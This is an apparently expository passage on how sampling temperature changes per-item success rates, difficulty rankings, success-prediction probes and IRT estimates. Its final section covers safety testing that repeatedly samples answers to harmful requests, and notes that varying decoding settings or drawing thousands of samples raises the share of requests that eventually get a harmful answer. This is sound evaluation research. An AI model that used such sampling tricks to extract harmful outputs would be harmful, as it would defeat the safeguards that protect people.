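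The improvements may have been small in absolute terms. If a problem's success rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts goes from 3% to 99%, but the rate itself rises by only about two percentage points. Small losses on a few easy problems can cancel such gains in the average. This pattern could also leave the order of the problems unchanged, with the hard ones becoming slightly easier and the easy ones slightly harder.

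Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, gave four Qwen3 models one greedy attempt per question and 1,024 attempts at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. For Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was again almost the same at every temperature on all five benchmarks, because the model solved most easy questions at every temperature. Matthew Renze concluded in 2024, from similar averages, that temperature hardly affects problem solving within a certain range. Wu and colleagues object that an average gives almost no weight to hard questions that a model solves once in several hundred attempts.

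The average success rate can also fall because the rates for some items drop while others barely change. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026), one model turns an arithmetic expression into a word problem, and a model then has to recover the expression from the words alone. The wording has to preserve more structure when the expression is more deeply nested. Suau and colleagues ran the test using Phi-4, with five random seeds at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1.0.

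Accuracy on expressions nested five levels deep fell from 34.6% at temperature 0 to 12.7% at temperature 1.0, while accuracy on expressions nested two levels deep stayed between 53% and 63% across temperatures. The overall average fell from 35.7% to 13.9%, which reflects the decline but not the stability of the two-level expressions, which made up only 15 of the 2,450 in the full set. With five seeds, each figure for that group is based on about 75 attempts, so its standard error is up to about six points, which could account for most of the ten-point range.

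Deeper expressions may be more sensitive to temperature because they give the model more chances to make an error it can't undo. Formatting may also have contributed. The share of word problems that passed an automatic check for stray mathematical notation and other faults fell from 89.6% to 70.5%. The shallow expressions were easier at every temperature, but a rule that labels anything below 30% "hard" would have relabeled the deeper group. These are group averages, so they can't show whether individual expressions changed order in difficulty.

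Older results already contained evidence that the individual success rates behind an average change with temperature. In the 2023 rule-following test of Llama-2 7B described earlier, about 71% of the cases had both passes and failures at temperature 0.9. Their success rates at that temperature must have differed from their rates under deterministic greedy decoding, which can only be 0 or 1. The test can't show how large the differences typically were.

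### Why one tuned temperature does nearly as well as a mixture

If each item has its own best temperature, spreading attempts over several temperatures should raise coverage. Orly and colleagues calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of attempts among temperatures. The best mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared once they chose the single temperature to suit the number of attempts, as happened with Mistral on LiveCodeBench.

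| Attempts per problem | Best single temperature | Coverage at that temperature | Coverage at T = 0.3 | Coverage with the best mixture | Coverage with an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.166 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.380 | 0.475 | 0.419 |
| 256 | 0.9 | 0.822 | 0.608 | 0.822 | 0.759 |
| 512 | 1.0 | 0.891 | 0.660 | 0.891 | 0.833 |

The best mixture and the best single temperature score the same to three decimal places. Both were chosen and scored on the same problems, but choosing them on all the problems except the one being scored gave almost the same results. Fixing the temperature at 0.3, which is best for a single attempt, would lose about a quarter of the available coverage at 512 attempts.

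Orly and colleagues give two reasons for the small advantage of mixing. One is that dividing attempts between two temperatures halves the number at each. Suppose that two items have the same peak rate $P_E$, but at different temperatures, and that both have a lower rate $P_C$ at a compromise temperature between them. If each item is practically unsolvable at the other's best temperature, then after $K$ attempts the chances of failure are

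$$\text{split: } (1-P_E)^{K/2} \qquad \text{compromise: } (1-P_C)^{K}$$

When the rates are low, splitting is better only if $P_E$ is more than about twice $P_C$. This is why the efficient range uses half the peak rate as its cutoff. If the profiles are bell-shaped and overlap, the threshold drops to about 1.65 times $P_C$.

For example, suppose each item's success rate peaks at 0.02 and is 40% lower, 0.012, at the compromise temperature. Splitting 100 attempts evenly between the two items' best temperatures solves each item with probability 0.64, while making all 100 at the compromise temperature solves it with probability 0.70. If the rate at the compromise temperature were only 0.005, that probability would fall to 0.39, and splitting would be better.

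The other reason is that coverage at a given number of attempts depends mainly on items whose hardness is close to that number. For an item of hardness $H$, one more attempt after $K$ attempts adds about

$$\frac{1}{H}e^{-K/H}$$

to the probability of having solved it. This gain is largest when $H=K$. Much easier items have almost certainly succeeded already, and much harder ones will almost certainly fail again. With 100 attempts, the gain is at least 37% of its maximum only for items with success rates between about 0.16% and 3%. A single temperature therefore only has to suit the items in that band. As the number of attempts grows, the band moves to harder items, which usually have higher peak temperatures.

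Choosing one temperature also works when the tuning set differs from the benchmark. Orly and colleagues randomly reweighted the items, chose the best temperature for the reweighted set, and scored it on the original set. Even with heavy reweighting, about 90% of the chosen temperatures lost less than 10% of the coverage.

This is useful for anyone who wants to solve as many items as possible, but it isn't evidence that success rates are stable. An item's rate could fall from 0.9 to 0.05 without measurably changing coverage at 512 attempts. The band argument explains why most such changes don't matter for coverage. Between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0, Mistral's average success rate on a single attempt fell by 23%, while its coverage at 512 attempts rose by 35%.

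The same limitation applies to decoding settings other than temperature, such as min-p, which discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. Orly and colleagues note that the argument about hardness covers virtually any sampling setting because it uses only success rates. An evaluator could find that one min-p value gives nearly the best possible coverage and still know little about how changing min-p affects individual items' success rates.

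### Solved at one temperature and never at another

Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that some hard questions can be solved at one temperature but not at another, however many attempts the model makes. When they pooled attempts from all temperatures, the share of questions solved at least once was on average 7.3 percentage points higher than with 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.6. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, the share rose from 60.0% to 73.3% (from 18 to 22 of the 30 problems).

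That comparison gives the pooled set about 12 times as many attempts, so the model would solve more questions even if temperature had no effect. If a question had a success rate of 0.001 at every temperature, the model would solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability 0.64. On average, the question would appear solvable at about eight of the 12 temperatures. Several such questions would make it look as if the model could solve different sets of questions at different temperatures.

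Wu and colleagues' clearest example is the 24th AIME 2025 problem, which asks for the number of zeros of $\sin(7\pi\sin(5x))$ between 0 and $2\pi$. Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none of 1,024 at temperature 0.9. The successful attempts reduced the problem to $\sin(5x)=k/7$ and counted the solutions for each whole number $k$ from −7 to 7, which no attempt at 0.9 did.

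These counts are too small to show a difference between the temperatures. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.29%, which is higher than the 0.20% observed at temperature 0.7. If the true rates were equal, two successes would both fall at the same temperature half the time. The description of the reasoning adds little, because the method missing at 0.9 is the one that led to the two correct answers at 0.7. With equal numbers of attempts, chance would become an unlikely explanation at about six successes at one temperature and none at the other. Even six would be too few if someone picked the most striking pair out of 12 temperatures and many questions.

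A true success rate of zero is also unlikely in principle. At any temperature above 0, the softmax gives every token some probability, so every correct response has some probability too. The rate can be exactly zero only if truncation, the length limit or numerical rounding rules out every correct response. Otherwise, an item that seems solvable at only one temperature has a low success rate at that temperature and a lower but nonzero one at the others.

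Wu and colleagues have better evidence because they compared similar numbers of attempts at one temperature and across several. They gave Qwen3-4B 13,312 attempts per AIME 2025 problem at temperature 0.7, and it solved no more problems than it had with 1,024. Spreading the attempts over different temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems, a gain of 6.67 percentage points. If a problem has no success in 13,312 attempts, its success rate at temperature 0.7 is probably below 0.023%. Several successes on the two extra problems at other temperatures would be good evidence of a temperature effect, but a single one could easily be luck. Wu and colleagues don't give those counts.

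The results also depend on how answers are graded. During the long run at temperature 0.7, Qwen3-4B produced correct final answers to some of the problems it had not solved before. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 check the reasoning on every AIME problem with a success rate of 3% or less, and it judged these solutions invalid. This check is sensible because AIME answers are whole numbers, which a model can sometimes guess. A grader that looked only at final answers would have counted these solutions as successes.

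Noise can also exaggerate how much items differ in their best temperature. Wu and colleagues report that each AIME problem has its own preferred temperature. But with 1,024 attempts at each of 12 temperatures, even an item whose true success rate was 0.50 at all of them would typically have a highest observed frequency of about 0.525, at a temperature determined by chance. The preferred temperatures of many such items would therefore appear to vary widely. The profiles that Orly and colleagues fitted are less vulnerable to this problem because each curve uses the results from all temperatures, so their evidence that peak temperatures differ between items is stronger.

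### Whether the order of items survives

The most direct test of order stability is a rank correlation between the items' success rates at two temperatures, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Wu and colleagues don't report one, but they plot each AIME 2025 problem's success rate at one temperature against its rate at another, for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Many problems have high rates at both temperatures, and some have no successes at either. A rank correlation calculated from these 30 problems would be imprecise, partly because some are tied at zero.

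Overall hardness doesn't determine how items rank at a particular temperature, but the profiles show that some rankings must change. If two items have the same peak rate at different temperatures, each is easier than the other at its own best temperature, so their order must reverse somewhere in between. For example, item A might have a rate of 0.30 at temperature 0.4 and 0.20 at temperature 1.0, while item B has rates of 0.20 and 0.30 at those temperatures. Both temperatures are in both items' efficient ranges, so a reversal can occur even when those ranges overlap completely. Orly and colleagues found that best temperatures varied between items of similar hardness, so such reversals almost certainly occur on their benchmarks.

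If item A's peak rate is more than twice item B's, A is easier than B at every temperature in A's efficient range. With peaks of 0.40 and 0.15, for instance, A's rate is at least 0.20 throughout that range, and B's rate never exceeds 0.15. This guarantee can't apply to two items with peaks above 0.5, because the higher peak would have to exceed 1. It also ends at the edge of A's range, where A's rate may drop quickly.

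It seems likely, then, that changing the temperature within an ordinary range rarely moves a problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts ahead of one it solves half the time. The order of similarly difficult items is much less stable. The rank correlation for a whole benchmark could therefore be high because it contains both very easy and very hard items, even if the ranking among its medium items changed considerably.

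A fair test would also have to separate the effect of temperature from sampling noise, which lowers the correlation even when the true order is the same. The researcher could split the attempts at each temperature in half, rank the items by success rate in each half, and correlate the rankings within and between temperatures. If the correlation were 0.95 between halves at the same temperature and 0.90 between halves at different temperatures, temperature would have changed the order only slightly. If the second correlation were 0.60, much of the order would have changed. The 1,500 attempts per item and temperature that Orly and colleagues typically collected would be enough for this comparison, including within narrow bands of difficulty.

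## Success rates as difficulty measures and as quantities to predict

Measuring an item's success rate takes many attempts, so researchers have tried to predict it from the question alone. A system that routes each question to the cheapest adequate model needs that prediction before any model has answered. The predictor learns from success rates observed under particular decoding settings, so its predictions apply under other settings only if the rates, or at least their order across items, stay similar.

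### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to estimate the probability that they know the answer to a question. They drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the training set contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The training minimised cross-entropy loss. For a question with success frequency $f$ and a prediction $p$, the average loss is

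$$L(p) = -f\ln p - (1-f)\ln(1-p)$$

Its derivative, $(p-f)/(p(1-p))$, is zero only at $p=f$. The best prediction for this question is therefore 0.67, even though each label is yes or no. A model trained this way learns to predict its success rate at temperature 1. If it had been trained on answers from greedy decoding, which is deterministic, it would have learned to predict only zeros and ones.

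Researchers still use this method. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) drew 20 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1, which gives 21 possible frequencies from 0 to 1. At a rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.11, or about two steps, so the estimates are less precise than the 0.05 spacing suggests.

### Reading success rates from activations

Lugoloobi and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained linear probes on its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe is a small separate predictor whose prediction is a weighted sum of the activations. They took the activations after the model had read the question and before it wrote its first token.

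Their main dataset was E2H-AMC, the competition problems with difficulty scores calibrated on students. They used 640 problems for training and 2,975 for testing. They trained one probe to predict the human difficulty score and another to predict the model's success frequency, which they measured over 50 attempts per problem for the Qwen models but only 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, because its attempts took a lot of compute. For comparison, they predicted the success frequency from the question's word frequencies and from its length. The table shows the rank correlation between predictions and labels on the test problems.

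| Model | Attempts per label | Human difficulty, probe | Own rate, probe | Own rate, word frequencies | Own rate, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 5 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 5 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

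The probes predicted human difficulty much better than they predicted the model's own success rate. Label noise can't explain this for the Qwen models if their intraclass correlation is near 0.4, as it is on other mathematics benchmarks, because 50 attempts per problem would then allow a correlation of up to 0.99 between predicted and measured success rates.

The result for human difficulty is less impressive than it looks, though. Word frequencies alone reached 0.72 to 0.74, presumably because harder competition problems cover different topics and use different vocabulary.

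The temperature used to produce the Qwen labels is also uncertain. Lugoloobi and colleagues state a default temperature of 1 for measuring success rates, but their list of settings gives 0.7 for both Qwen mathematics models.

### Why prediction gets worse with more reasoning

For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rates fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that long reasoning makes information about difficulty harder for a linear probe to find. However, majority-vote accuracy on these problems also rose from 60% to 84%, so many more of the success rates the probe had to predict must have been close to 1.

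With five attempts there are only six possible frequencies, and a rank correlation loses size when many items are tied. If a share $f_j$ of the items has frequency $j/5$, a predictor that gives every item a different score can reach at most about

$$\sqrt{1-\sum_j f_j^3}$$

even if it puts the six groups in perfect order. Suppose that at low effort 45% of the problems had five successes and 25% had none, with the rest spread evenly over the values between. Suppose that at high effort the shares were 75% and 10%. These invented shares roughly fit the two accuracies. The highest possible correlation would then drop from 0.94 to 0.76, and a probe that lost the same proportion would go from 0.58 to 0.47. That would account for more than half of the fall before counting the chance errors in five-attempt labels. Those errors lower the correlation on the test problems, and they also make the probe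 itself worse, since it learned from only 640 noisy labels.

Between low and high effort, the correlation fell by 40% for word frequencies and 37% for length, compared with 31% for the probe. The two text-based predictors use no activations, so their decline can't be explained by reasoning making information harder to read from the activations. The success frequencies must have become noisier, come to contain more ties, or become less related to the content of the question.

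Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the majority vote over five answers would be correct. They report the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen solved item higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over three benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, but the results on the individual benchmarks are very different from the average.

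| Effort | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.778 |
| Medium | 0.850 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| High | 0.860 | 0.686 | 0.286 |

On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the probe's performance didn't fall. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and GPT-OSS-20B failed two of them at high effort. The figure of 0.286 therefore depends on how the probe ranked those two problems against the other 28, and either one could change it by up to 0.5. On GSM8K, the model failed about 6% of the questions at high effort. Some of those failures may come from wrong answer keys, which Zhang and colleagues found in that benchmark. No measure of difficulty could be expected to predict such failures.

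This doesn't rule out a real loss of information on the competition problems, where effort changed far more outcomes than on MATH. At high effort, a nonlinear probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear one, which weakly suggests that the information was still there in another form. But when the probes predicted success rates instead, the nonlinear probe's performance fell even more than the linear one's. The results show that success rates from five high-effort attempts are hard to predict, but they don't establish whether the activations hold less information.

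An easy check would be to relabel the Qwen problems using only 5 of their 50 attempts. With an intraclass correlation of 0.4, the extra noise alone should lower the probe's correlation from 0.64 to about 0.57, almost exactly the correlation found for GPT-OSS-20B at low effort.

Researchers can also correct a correlation for label noise by dividing it by the square root of the labels' reliability, but they need a good estimate of that reliability. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied the standard correction, which uses the reliabilities of both measurements, to two difficulty scores for training images. The corrected correlations exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 of 100 image classes because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero. Li and Ni recommend correcting only when the reliabilities are significantly above zero, and using the upper ends of their confidence intervals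 in the correction. In their simulations, this more than halved the squared error with 500 items but rarely changed anything with 50 items and low reliability.

### Stable predictions of a changing target

Lugoloobi and colleagues write that prediction of success "remains stable across sampling temperatures and majority voting thresholds". However, they sampled from each model at only one temperature, so the closest test of this claim is their comparison of greedy decoding with a majority vote over five sampled answers.

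| Model | AUROC, greedy | AUROC, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Only one of the three models had nearly the same AUROC both times. The comparison also changes two things at once, since a majority vote uses a different temperature from a greedy answer and combines several attempts.

Even identical AUROCs would not show that success rates are stable, because Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a new probe for each target. For example, a model might solve most geometry items and few algebra items at temperature 0.2, and the reverse at temperature 1.0. A probe that detects the topic could, after retraining, predict success equally well at both temperatures even though the items' order of difficulty had reversed.

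A probe that isn't retrained can't account for two items switching order when the temperature changes. Temperature is applied to the logits when a token is sampled, so the activations before the first token are the same at every temperature. The probe therefore gives each item a single score, and its ranking can be right at two temperatures only if the items keep their order. Effort is different because the effort level is part of GPT-OSS-20B's prompt, so changing it can change the activations.

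Training a probe on success rates at one temperature and testing it at another helps show whether what it predicts carries over. Suppose a probe trained on rates at temperature 0.2 has a correlation of 0.64 with those rates but 0.45 with the rates at 1.0, while a probe retrained at 1.0 reaches 0.64 there. If the labels are equally reliable, the two sets of rates are equally predictable but different. If the first probe reached 0.64 at both temperatures, the part of the items' ranking by success rate that it can predict would have carried over, though the rest might still have changed.

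*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a forecasting model on 296 questions, with 10 attempts per question at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. The model's stated confidence averaged about 50%, but it was right about 37% of the time, and this gap hardly changed with temperature. Here too, individual questions may have become easier or harder even though average overconfidence was stable.

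A router can use success rates that vary with decoding settings, as long as the model runs under the settings that produced the probe's labels. Lugoloobi and colleagues routed MATH problems among two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels, treating each level as a separate model with its own probe. Using high effort for every problem gave 92.0% accuracy, and one version of the router reached 91.7% at about a quarter of the cost. If the operator changed the temperature, they would need to retest the probes and perhaps collect new labels.

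### Hard for people and hard for models

Human difficulty has the advantage of not depending on any model's settings. How well it can substitute for a model's success rate depends on how closely the two agree, and several results suggest that the agreement is limited and weakens with reasoning.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses 339 mathematics problems from the Korean university entrance exam. Official statistics give the share of several hundred thousand examinees who got each problem wrong. This error rate explained 27% of the variation between problems in average model accuracy when models answered almost immediately, and 18% when they reasoned first. The points that examiners assign to a problem explained 15% and 5%, respectively.

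Reasoning models still wrote more on problems that people found hard, by about 102 tokens for each percentage point of human error. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer answers to problems that were hard for students, even when the model was likely to solve them. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a poor measure of how likely it is to fail.

The relationship with human difficulty probably weakens between the two conditions partly because some scores are near 0% or 100%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 37.4% at low effort to 99.4% at high effort, which leaves about two of the 339 problems unsolved. Its results at high effort therefore barely differ between problems, so there is little variation for human difficulty to predict. Without reasoning, many models scored below 10%, which also compresses the differences between problems.

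Effort may also change the order of items by success rate. Park and colleagues describe cases in which a model that reasoned for longer got problems wrong that it had previously got right. These were mostly problems that people found easy, while many harder problems went from wrong to right. If the underlying success rates moved in the same way, some pairs of items changed places. Outcomes can also flip between two runs by chance, so confirming this would require repeated attempts at each effort level.

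Adjusting the temperature doesn't make the same items hard for models as for people. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested whether 18 open models could replace pupils in trial runs of multiple-choice tests. Larger models put nearly all their probability on one option, so for each model and group of items, the researchers chose the temperature that best matched the spread of pupils' answers. They chose it using the same data they tested the models on, which favours the models.

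The models' probability of a correct answer correlated only modestly with the share of pupils who answered correctly. The correlations were highest, from 0.32 to 0.56, on a set of reading questions for intermediate learners of English. On some history questions for fourth-graders, several models had significantly negative correlations. A higher temperature can make a model's answers as varied as those of a class of pupils, but the items the model is most certain about may still not be the ones pupils find easiest.

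### Difficulty estimated from many models

Item response theory can estimate an item's difficulty from the results of models instead of people. Under the one-parameter formula, a model with ability 2 solves an item of difficulty 1 with probability 0.73, and a model with ability 0 solves it with probability 0.27. The fit adjusts all abilities and difficulties together to best match the observed results. It therefore accounts for which models tried each item, since failures are weaker evidence that an item is hard when only weak models have tried it than when strong ones have. However, when every model attempts every item the same number of times, the one-parameter fit gives the same ranking of items as their average success rates.

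Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For the benchmarks that didn't involve agents, they used 12 models with between 1.7 and 397 billion parameters. Each model attempted each item up to 32 times at its own recommended temperature and top-p. They repeated the estimation with one model left out at a time and concluded that 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates.

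A check of this kind is easier to pass than it seems, because the full and reduced estimates share 11 of their 12 models. Take the simple case where an item's difficulty is its average over the models and all models vary equally. If the correlation between any two models is $r$, the correlation between the averages of 12 and 11 models is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r+(1-r)/12}{r+(1-r)/11}}$$

This is 0.957 when the models are uncorrelated ($r=0$) and 0.993 when $r=0.3$. A leave-one-out correlation of 0.97 would therefore be good evidence that no single model dominates the estimates, but weak evidence that the models agree about which items are hard. Splitting the models into two groups of six is a stricter test of agreement, because the correlation between the groups' averages would be 0 when $r=0$ and 0.72 when $r=0.3$.

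Strong agreement between models would not show the effect of decoding settings. Each model had only one setting, so leaving out a model also removed its setting. All 12 models might agree on one order of difficulty at their recommended settings and on a different order at temperature 0.2.

An evaluator could add this information by entering the same model at two temperatures as two separate takers. The one-parameter formula, with its single order of difficulty for every taker, would then be a bad choice. The two-parameter version multiplies the gap between ability $\theta$ and difficulty $b$ by the item's discrimination $a$, which controls how strongly success depends on ability:

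$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = a(\theta-b)$$

The earlier one-token model has this form, since its log-odds, $\Delta/T-\ln m$, equal $\Delta\left(1/T-\ln m/\Delta\right)$. An item's discrimination is the correct token's lead $\Delta$, its difficulty is $\ln m/\Delta$, and the taker's ability is $1/T$. Lowering the temperature acts like raising ability, and it increases the log-odds more for items with larger leads.

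Item C, with one rival 0.5 logits behind, has a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0. Item D, with 50 rivals 2.5 logits behind, has a discrimination of 2.5 and a difficulty of 1.56. Although D has the higher difficulty parameter, it is easier than C at every temperature below 0.51. A one-parameter model fitted to attempts at several temperatures would have to rank the two items in the same order at every temperature, and that order would depend on which temperatures the evaluator included.

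### Averaging over a setting or fixing it

Any difficulty estimate averages over some conditions and holds others fixed. Li and Ni propose deciding which conditions to average over before looking at the data. They average over a condition if the reported result doesn't name its value and its values are interchangeable, as with the order of the answer options. If the result names the value, as in "two-shot accuracy" (the prompt includes two solved examples), they analyse each value separately. In doubtful cases they keep the values separate, because wrongly combining them does more damage than wrongly separating them.

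Li and Ni's clearest case compares two models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples in the prompt and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two conditions puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points, a gap that matches neither condition. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, and averaging gave a single winner in 15 of them.

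Analyzing conditions separately reduces statistical power somewhat. In simulations where the two conditions agreed, the separate analysis gave the correct result for 89.5% of pairs, while the averaged analysis detected a difference in nearly all of them. Where the conditions disagreed, the averaged analysis wrongly produced an overall winner for 64.6% of pairs, and the separate analysis never did.

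They also measured how reliably a single prompt shows which items are hard for a model. They gave 15 models 32 versions of the questions, combining four wordings and four option orders, with and without examples. For every model, the reliability of item difficulty from one version was at most 0.65, so a predictor of difficulty averaged over versions could have a correlation of at most 0.81 with labels from a single version. More attempts with the same prompt would not remove this limit, since they would only measure more precisely how hard the item is in that wording. Averaging over versions does improve reliability. On three of the benchmarks, averaging all 32 gave a reliability of at least 0.91 for every model whose single-version reliability was 0.2 or higher.

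Li and Ni varied the prompts but not the decoding settings. They scored each model by its most likely answer letter, without sampling, so their results can't show how much temperature reorders items. But their rule also applies to decoding settings. The random seed is a condition to average over, because nobody cares about an item's difficulty under one particular seed. Temperature is normally a condition to fix and state. Success rates measured at 0.2 can't replace those measured at 1.0 if the change raises some items' rates and lowers others'. The same goes for top-p, effort and the answer-length limit.

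The invented items from the first section show the problem with averaging success rates across temperatures. Item B had a success rate of 0.10 at temperature 0.2 and 0.50 at 1.0, while item C had rates of 0.50 and 0.30. Their averages are 0.30 and 0.40, so B looks harder overall, but it is harder only at 0.2. B's average is also far from its success rate at either temperature.

Averaging success rates over temperature makes sense for an application whose users choose different temperatures. If each temperature is weighted by how often users choose it, the average is the probability that an answer is correct when the temperature is drawn at those frequencies. The weights belong with the reported result. An average over an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 2 has no such meaning, because it would change if the researcher had stopped at 1.5.

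Claims about which of two items is harder can follow the same rule. An evaluator could compare the items separately at each temperature and call one harder only if its success rate is clearly lower at all of them. If the order clearly reverses, which item is harder depends on temperature. A benchmark of 500 items has 124,750 pairs, so the confidence intervals would have to allow for that many comparisons. Most pairs of similar difficulty would probably remain undecided, but an item solved 90% of the time would be easy to separate from one solved 2% of the time at each temperature tested.

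## How often a model gives harmful answers under repeated sampling

Safety testers repeatedly sample a model's answers to requests it should refuse, such as a request for help with fraud. They count each harmful answer as a success, and often call the share of harmful answers the attack success rate. This rate measures how often the model complies, not how capable it is. A model that refuses 99 times in 100 may still be able to give accurate, detailed help, and the advice from a model that always complies may be too vague to use. Refusals can also make a capability test underestimate what a model can do.

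A mathematics problem has a reference answer, but a harmful request doesn't. A classifier or a second language model usually labels the answers, and its mistakes enter the rate directly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected observed rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed rate}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

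Here $\alpha$ is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. If a model nearly always refuses, most of the flagged answers can be false alarms. Suppose the true rate is 0.01 and the grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones. The observed rate is then 0.029, almost three times the true rate. More attempts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the grader's errors.

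Grader errors can also make equally harmful models appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. The observed rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes a different mix of false alarms and misses on each model.

### The same average with a different spread

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how decoding settings affect these rates. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts under 49 settings of temperature, top-k and top-p, then added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. Their main model was Llama 2 13B Chat, released in 2023, so the results are more useful as a lesson about measurement than as evidence about today's models.

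The average rate of harmful answers per attempt stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the rate fell for many prompts and rose from practically 0 to slightly above it for others, and these changes roughly cancelled in the average. Orly and colleagues found two kinds of temperature profile for correct answers, one falling from 1 and the other rising from 0, that would produce the same pattern.

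Even a small increase from zero in a prompt's rate of harmful answers matters, because the chance of getting at least one harmful answer grows with the number of samples. The table shows four invented sets of ten prompts, each with an average rate of 0.1.

| Rates of the ten prompts | Average rate | Prompts with a harmful answer in 50 attempts (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| One at 1, nine at 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
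| One at 0.91, nine at 0.01 | 0.1 | 46% |
| One at 0.55, nine at 0.05 | 0.1 | 93% |
| All ten at 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.5% |

In the first set, one prompt always gets a harmful answer and the others never do, so further attempts don't change the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer. The second set's per-prompt rates differ from the first's by at most 0.09, yet its share after 50 attempts is more than four times as high. In the last set, each prompt has a $1-0.9^{50}$ chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 attempts.

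The last column is the average pass@k, with a harmful answer counted as a success. For any set of prompts with an average single-attempt rate of $m$, it lies between these two extremes: $m$, when every prompt's rate is 0 or 1, and $1-(1-m)^k$, when all the rates are equal. With an average rate of 0.2 and 49 attempts, it could be anywhere from 20% to more than 99.99%. The single-attempt average is therefore almost useless for predicting how many prompts will eventually produce a harmful answer.

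The single-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature for Llama 2 7B Chat, so the flat average does not hold for every model. The results at the highest temperatures are less certain because Chouldechova and colleagues assume a perfect grader in this part of their argument. Text sampled at temperature 2.0 is often incoherent, and one wrongly flagged answer in 49 is enough to count a prompt as a success. Huang and colleagues, who had released the grader, found that it flagged some answers containing only special tokens, which they had to filter out.

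Success rates can also mislead when the prompts are harmless. Llama 2 7B Chat was given 50 attempts at temperature 2.0 on each of a second set of 160 prompts, and it gave at least one "harmful" answer to 83% of them. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of these prompts, which came from another study, were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, there was only one where an answer would clearly have violated the policy being tested.

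Comparisons between methods also need equal numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported that varying the decoding settings succeeded on 89% of prompts, compared with 31% for a competing method. They picked the most harmful-looking of 392 answers per prompt for the 89% figure but used a single answer per prompt for the 31% figure. With 392 attempts, even a prompt with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success.

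### Many attempts and false alarms

Newer models show a similar increase with repetition. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models. For each request, they took one greedy answer and then 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
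|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of attempts, but the share also rose steadily when Angell and colleagues drew more samples at a fixed temperature of 1.0. The ranking of models also changed with the number of samples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more.

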